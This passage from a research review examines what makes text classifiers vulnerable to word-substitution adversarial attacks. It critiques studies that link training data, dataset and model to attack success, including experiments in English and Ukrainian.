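In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove that for long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights spoil the fit. They also warn that a preference for low sensitivity does not always help on real data.

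*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) goes further for randomly initialised transformers, proving that if the input is long enough, there is some string for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. This rules out copying the first bit, because flipping that bit must always change the output. In experiments, however, transformers did learn to copy the first bit at practical lengths, so the theorem is a poor guide to what a classifier can learn from a review of a few dozen words.

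Low sensitivity can also be harmful. *Trapped by simplicity* trained transformers on bit strings with random errors and tested whether they had learned the true function. The best function for guessing the label from noisy input is often less sensitive than the true one, because any single bit might be wrong. The transformers tended to learn this less sensitive function. LSTMs also failed to learn the true function, but because they overfit the training data. By analogy, a sentiment classifier trained on badly garbled reviews might learn to give too little weight to "not".

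Whether a bias toward low sensitivity helps a transformer therefore depends on the task. It should make the model less likely to change its prediction when a typo leaves the label unchanged, but also when changing one word reverses the meaning.

### Predicting attack success from the training data

Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, tried to predict a classifier's robustness before fine-tuning it. They started with nine public text corpora. Four were Amazon and Yelp reviews, each in a two-label and a five-label version. The other five contained news, encyclopedia entries, questions from Yahoo, requests to a bank, and tweets labelled by emoji.

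They built each data point for their predictor in four steps:

1. Choose a corpus at random and sample 900 training texts and 100 validation texts from it.
2. Calculate 13 features of the training sample, such as average text length, the number of classes and how far apart the classes are.
3. Fine-tune a model on the sample.
4. Attack it with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug on a set of 100 test texts that stays the same for that corpus, and average the success rates.

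After collecting 500 data points, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They measured its success with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the actual attack rates).

In what Dang and colleagues call interpolation, the forest made predictions for new samples from corpora it had already seen, with an R² of 0.904 for BERT and 0.972 for RoBERTa. In extrapolation, the samples came from unseen corpora, and R² was 0.885 for BERT and 0.900 for RoBERTa. They conclude that fine-tuning data correlates strongly with robustness.

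#### Five hundred points from nine corpora

The 500 points are not independent, because those from the same corpus (about 56 on average) share the same 100 test texts. A program could do well in interpolation by recognising the corpus from its features and returning that corpus's average attack rate.

For BERT, the reported typical error was 5.5 percentage points and the R² was 0.904, so the actual rates must have had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If rates within a corpus typically differed from that corpus's average by 5.5 points, a program given only the name of the corpus would also reach an R² of about 0.90 by predicting the average.

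The effect of the number of classes is hard to separate from the effect of the corpus, because the news corpus has four classes, the Yahoo questions ten and the encyclopedia entries fourteen. Dang and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly regrouping the labels of the bank requests and the emoji tweets into 2, 4, 5, 10 or 14 classes, which varied the number of classes while keeping the source of the texts the same. But some of the new classes combined unrelated labels, such as five different emoji, which probably made them harder to learn.

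Extrapolation is a better test because the forest can't have memorised the averages of unseen corpora. But the forest was trained on five corpora, validated on two and tested on only two. An unseen corpus could also closely resemble one in the training set, such as the five-label version of the same Amazon reviews. Results also depended heavily on the method. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, had an R² of 0.892 for BERT and 0.959 for RoBERTa in interpolation, but only 0.394 and 0.139 in extrapolation. Linear regression did much better in extrapolation, with R² values of 0.871 and 0.829.

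A simple and useful reanalysis would subtract the corpus average from each data point's attack rate and from each of its features, then recalculate R². If the features still predicted the remaining differences, they would contain information about the training sample other than which corpus it came from.

#### The leading features and their direction

The most useful features were two measures of how far apart the classes are, followed by the number of unique tokens. One of these measures, Fisher's ratio, divides the variation between class averages by the variation within classes. If two equally common classes have averages of −1 and 1 and each has a variance of 1, the ratio is 1. Moving the averages to −2 and 2 raises it to 4.

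The second measure, the Calinski–Harabasz index, normally rises with class separation, as Fisher's ratio does, but Dang and colleagues print its formula inverted. This explains why they link robustness to a low Fisher's ratio and a high index. Both results mean that models were easier to attack when their classes were further apart. The measures contain almost the same information, so the two results are not independent evidence.

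This direction is surprising and does not fit well with their other explanations. They also found less robustness with more classes, which they attribute to more overlap between the classes. So they link lower robustness to both separation and overlap. According to the paper, sparser embeddings lead to more robust models, but according to the poster by Dang and colleagues, denser ones do.

Earlier research doesn't resolve whether robustness depends on the task and the dataset. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, notes that low-density regions of the data contain too few examples to be described accurately. It also reports that some distributions make robust classification impossible, because expanding the region where a classifier errs even slightly takes in many more inputs.

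#### Why prediction is not cause

The authors present their method as a way to isolate the effect of the training data, but the training and test texts come from the same corpus. If the training texts are long, the test texts are usually long too, and an attack has more words to choose from. A feature of the training data could therefore predict attack success only because it correlates with a feature of the test texts, without affecting the model's robustness.

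The importance scores have the same limitation. They come from shuffling one feature's values and measuring how much worse the forest's predictions become, which shows how much the forest relies on that feature. Testing whether vocabulary size affects robustness would require training sets from one corpus that differ in vocabulary size but have the same number of examples, text length and label balance. The tester would then fine-tune several models on each set and attack them all on the same texts.

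Dang and colleagues also trained the forest on results from three models and predicted those of a fourth. R² ranged from 0.62 when the fourth model was DistilBERT to 0.81 when it was BERT. This suggests that the training sets associated with high attack success tend to be the same across these encoders, though much of the result could again be explained by the forest identifying the corpus.

The forest can still be useful for quick screening. For one model, it produced a prediction in 153 seconds, while fine-tuning and attacking the model took 4,808 seconds.

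### Changing the training data within one task

Fewer studies keep the task and the test texts fixed while changing the training set. In *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (2024), participants used a tool to pick out machine-generated texts with correct labels. The researchers trained models on these texts and compared them with a model trained on a random selection of similar size. They ran 100 character-level attacks on each model:

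| Dataset | Success rate, random selection | Average success rate, inspected texts | Participants whose data gave a more robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetEval | 50% | 34% | 7 of 7 |
| SST-2 | 61% | 59% | 4 of 8 |

The result for TweetEval suggests that better labels can improve robustness without any change to the model or the task. But the comparison depends on a single random selection for each dataset. If the model trained on that selection was unusually fragile, all seven inspected sets would look better by comparison. With 100 attacks, the sampling error for the random selection is about ±10 points, not counting variation from the training seed, so the 2-point difference on SST-2 is too small to mean much.

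The effect of new training data may also depend on the task. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) added edited examples to training sets with ten texts per class. Some edits kept the label, while others changed both the text and its label. The researchers tested 11 models with three attacks on 100 texts each. Training with edits that changed the label raised robustness by 4% on average, while edits that kept it lowered robustness by 1%.

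Topic classifiers became more robust with the added data, but sentiment classifiers did not, although their accuracy rose by 5% on average. Among the sentiment models, the correlation between accuracy and robustness was −0.28. This is weak and based on few models, but it is another reason not to expect more accurate models to be more robust.

### Crossing models with datasets

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on film-review sentences and news topics. Their own attack, GAversary, keeps a population of partly edited texts and combines the most promising ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent before any attack and under BAE, A2T (a gradient-guided word attack) and GAversary:

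| Model | Film reviews: none / BAE / A2T / GAversary | News: none / BAE / A2T / GAversary |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 76.8 / 27.6 / 44.3 / 5.8 | 91.6 / 73.9 / 82.2 / 56.9 |
| LSTM | 77.9 / 25.0 / 38.6 / 7.0 | 91.6 / 73.5 / 77.5 / 62.1 |
| BERT | 84.2 / 36.5 / 59.8 / 19.5 | 95.1 / 81.6 / 82.9 / 73.2 |

Accuracy under attack depends more on the dataset than on the model. Under GAversary, BERT's accuracy is 14 to 16 points higher than the convolutional network's on the same dataset. Each model's accuracy is 51 to 55 points higher on news than on film reviews, and only 11 to 15 points of that gap existed before the attack. BERT's advantage also varies by dataset. Under A2T, it leads the convolutional network by 15 points on film reviews but by less than 1 on news.

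This comparison can't separate the three questions either. The news corpus has a different task, twice as many labels, more than ten times as many training texts, and test texts about twice as long. GAversary also sets no minimum similarity, and Singh and colleagues did not have people check the labels. Replacing a few words can easily reverse the verdict of a 20-word film review, while a news story usually contains several clues to its topic.

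Which dataset looks more robust can depend on the attack. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, covers three models, six datasets and twelve attack methods. Its climate-change dataset looks slightly more robust than one of the others under BAE, which succeeded on 52% of attempts against 61%, but far less robust under a genetic attack, which succeeded on 67% against 13%.

#### The Ukrainian experiment

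Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, found a similar reversal in Ukrainian. They fine-tuned three encoders on three datasets with the same settings. Ukr-RoBERTa was trained on Ukrainian text, XLM-RoBERTa on text in 100 languages, and the model they call SBERT on pairs of sentences with the same meaning in several languages.

Because no counter-fitted embeddings exist for Ukrainian, Mudryi and Ignatenko ran TextFooler with a synonym dictionary and used software to put each replacement into the right grammatical form. For BERT-Attack, they generated replacements with XLM-RoBERTa-large. They also tried every available synonym for the 1,000 most common words, one at a time, and kept the most harmful replacement for each text.

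The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for Ukr-RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and SBERT, in that order:

| Dataset | One word | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (one to five stars) | 12.6 / 9.1 / 10.6 | 40.3 / 28.2 / 27.9 | 13.0 / 10.6 / 12.8 |
| News headlines (five topics) | 2.7 / 5.7 / 5.2 | 15.4 / 10.6 / 10.8 | 19.9 / 24.4 / 27.0 |
| Telegram posts (manipulative or not) | 5.3 / 2.8 / 7.1 | 33.8 / 32.7 / 36.6 | 23.0 / 18.6 / 24.6 |

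Under TextFooler, the average loss ranges from 12 to 34 points across datasets, but only from 24 to 30 across models. Whether headlines or reviews are more robust depends on the attack. Headlines have the smallest loss under TextFooler and the largest under BERT-Attack, while reviews have a large loss under TextFooler and the smallest under BERT-Attack.

The paper reports Ukr-RoBERTa's clean accuracy on headlines as 88.6% in the TextFooler results but 98.8% elsewhere, so the model's loss under TextFooler could be about 26 points instead of 15. Even with the larger loss, headlines would still have the lowest average loss under that attack.

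The review results also need a correction for chance. About 71% of the reviews have five stars, so a classifier that always predicted five stars would be about 71% accurate. The encoders' clean accuracy was only 76% to 78%. Some of the accuracy they lose under attack may therefore come from no longer predicting five stars on reviews where a less accurate classifier would have kept doing so.

The attacks often changed the meaning as well. In manual checks of 100 examples per dataset and attack, only 23% to 40% of the one-word replacements kept both the meaning and the grammatical form, compared with 38% to 51% for TextFooler and 36% to 42% for BERT-Attack. In one case, a review praising a cookie became praise for milk, which changes the meaning but not the star rating. We therefore can't infer from these percentages how many labels were wrong. The same kind of replacement could more easily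 make the label wrong in a headline, which has only 11 words on average and may depend on one of them for its topic.

Results from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, suggest that the reversal comes at least partly from the edited texts. Mudryi and Ignatenko tested it on the original texts and on edited versions that had already fooled the encoders. On headlines, its accuracy fell by 0.8 points with TextFooler's edits and 10.8 with BERT-Attack's. On reviews, it fell by 15.0 and 7.8. The attacks didn't use GPT-4o to find these edits, but its accuracy also fell least on headlines with TextFooler's edits and most on headlines with BERT-Attack's.
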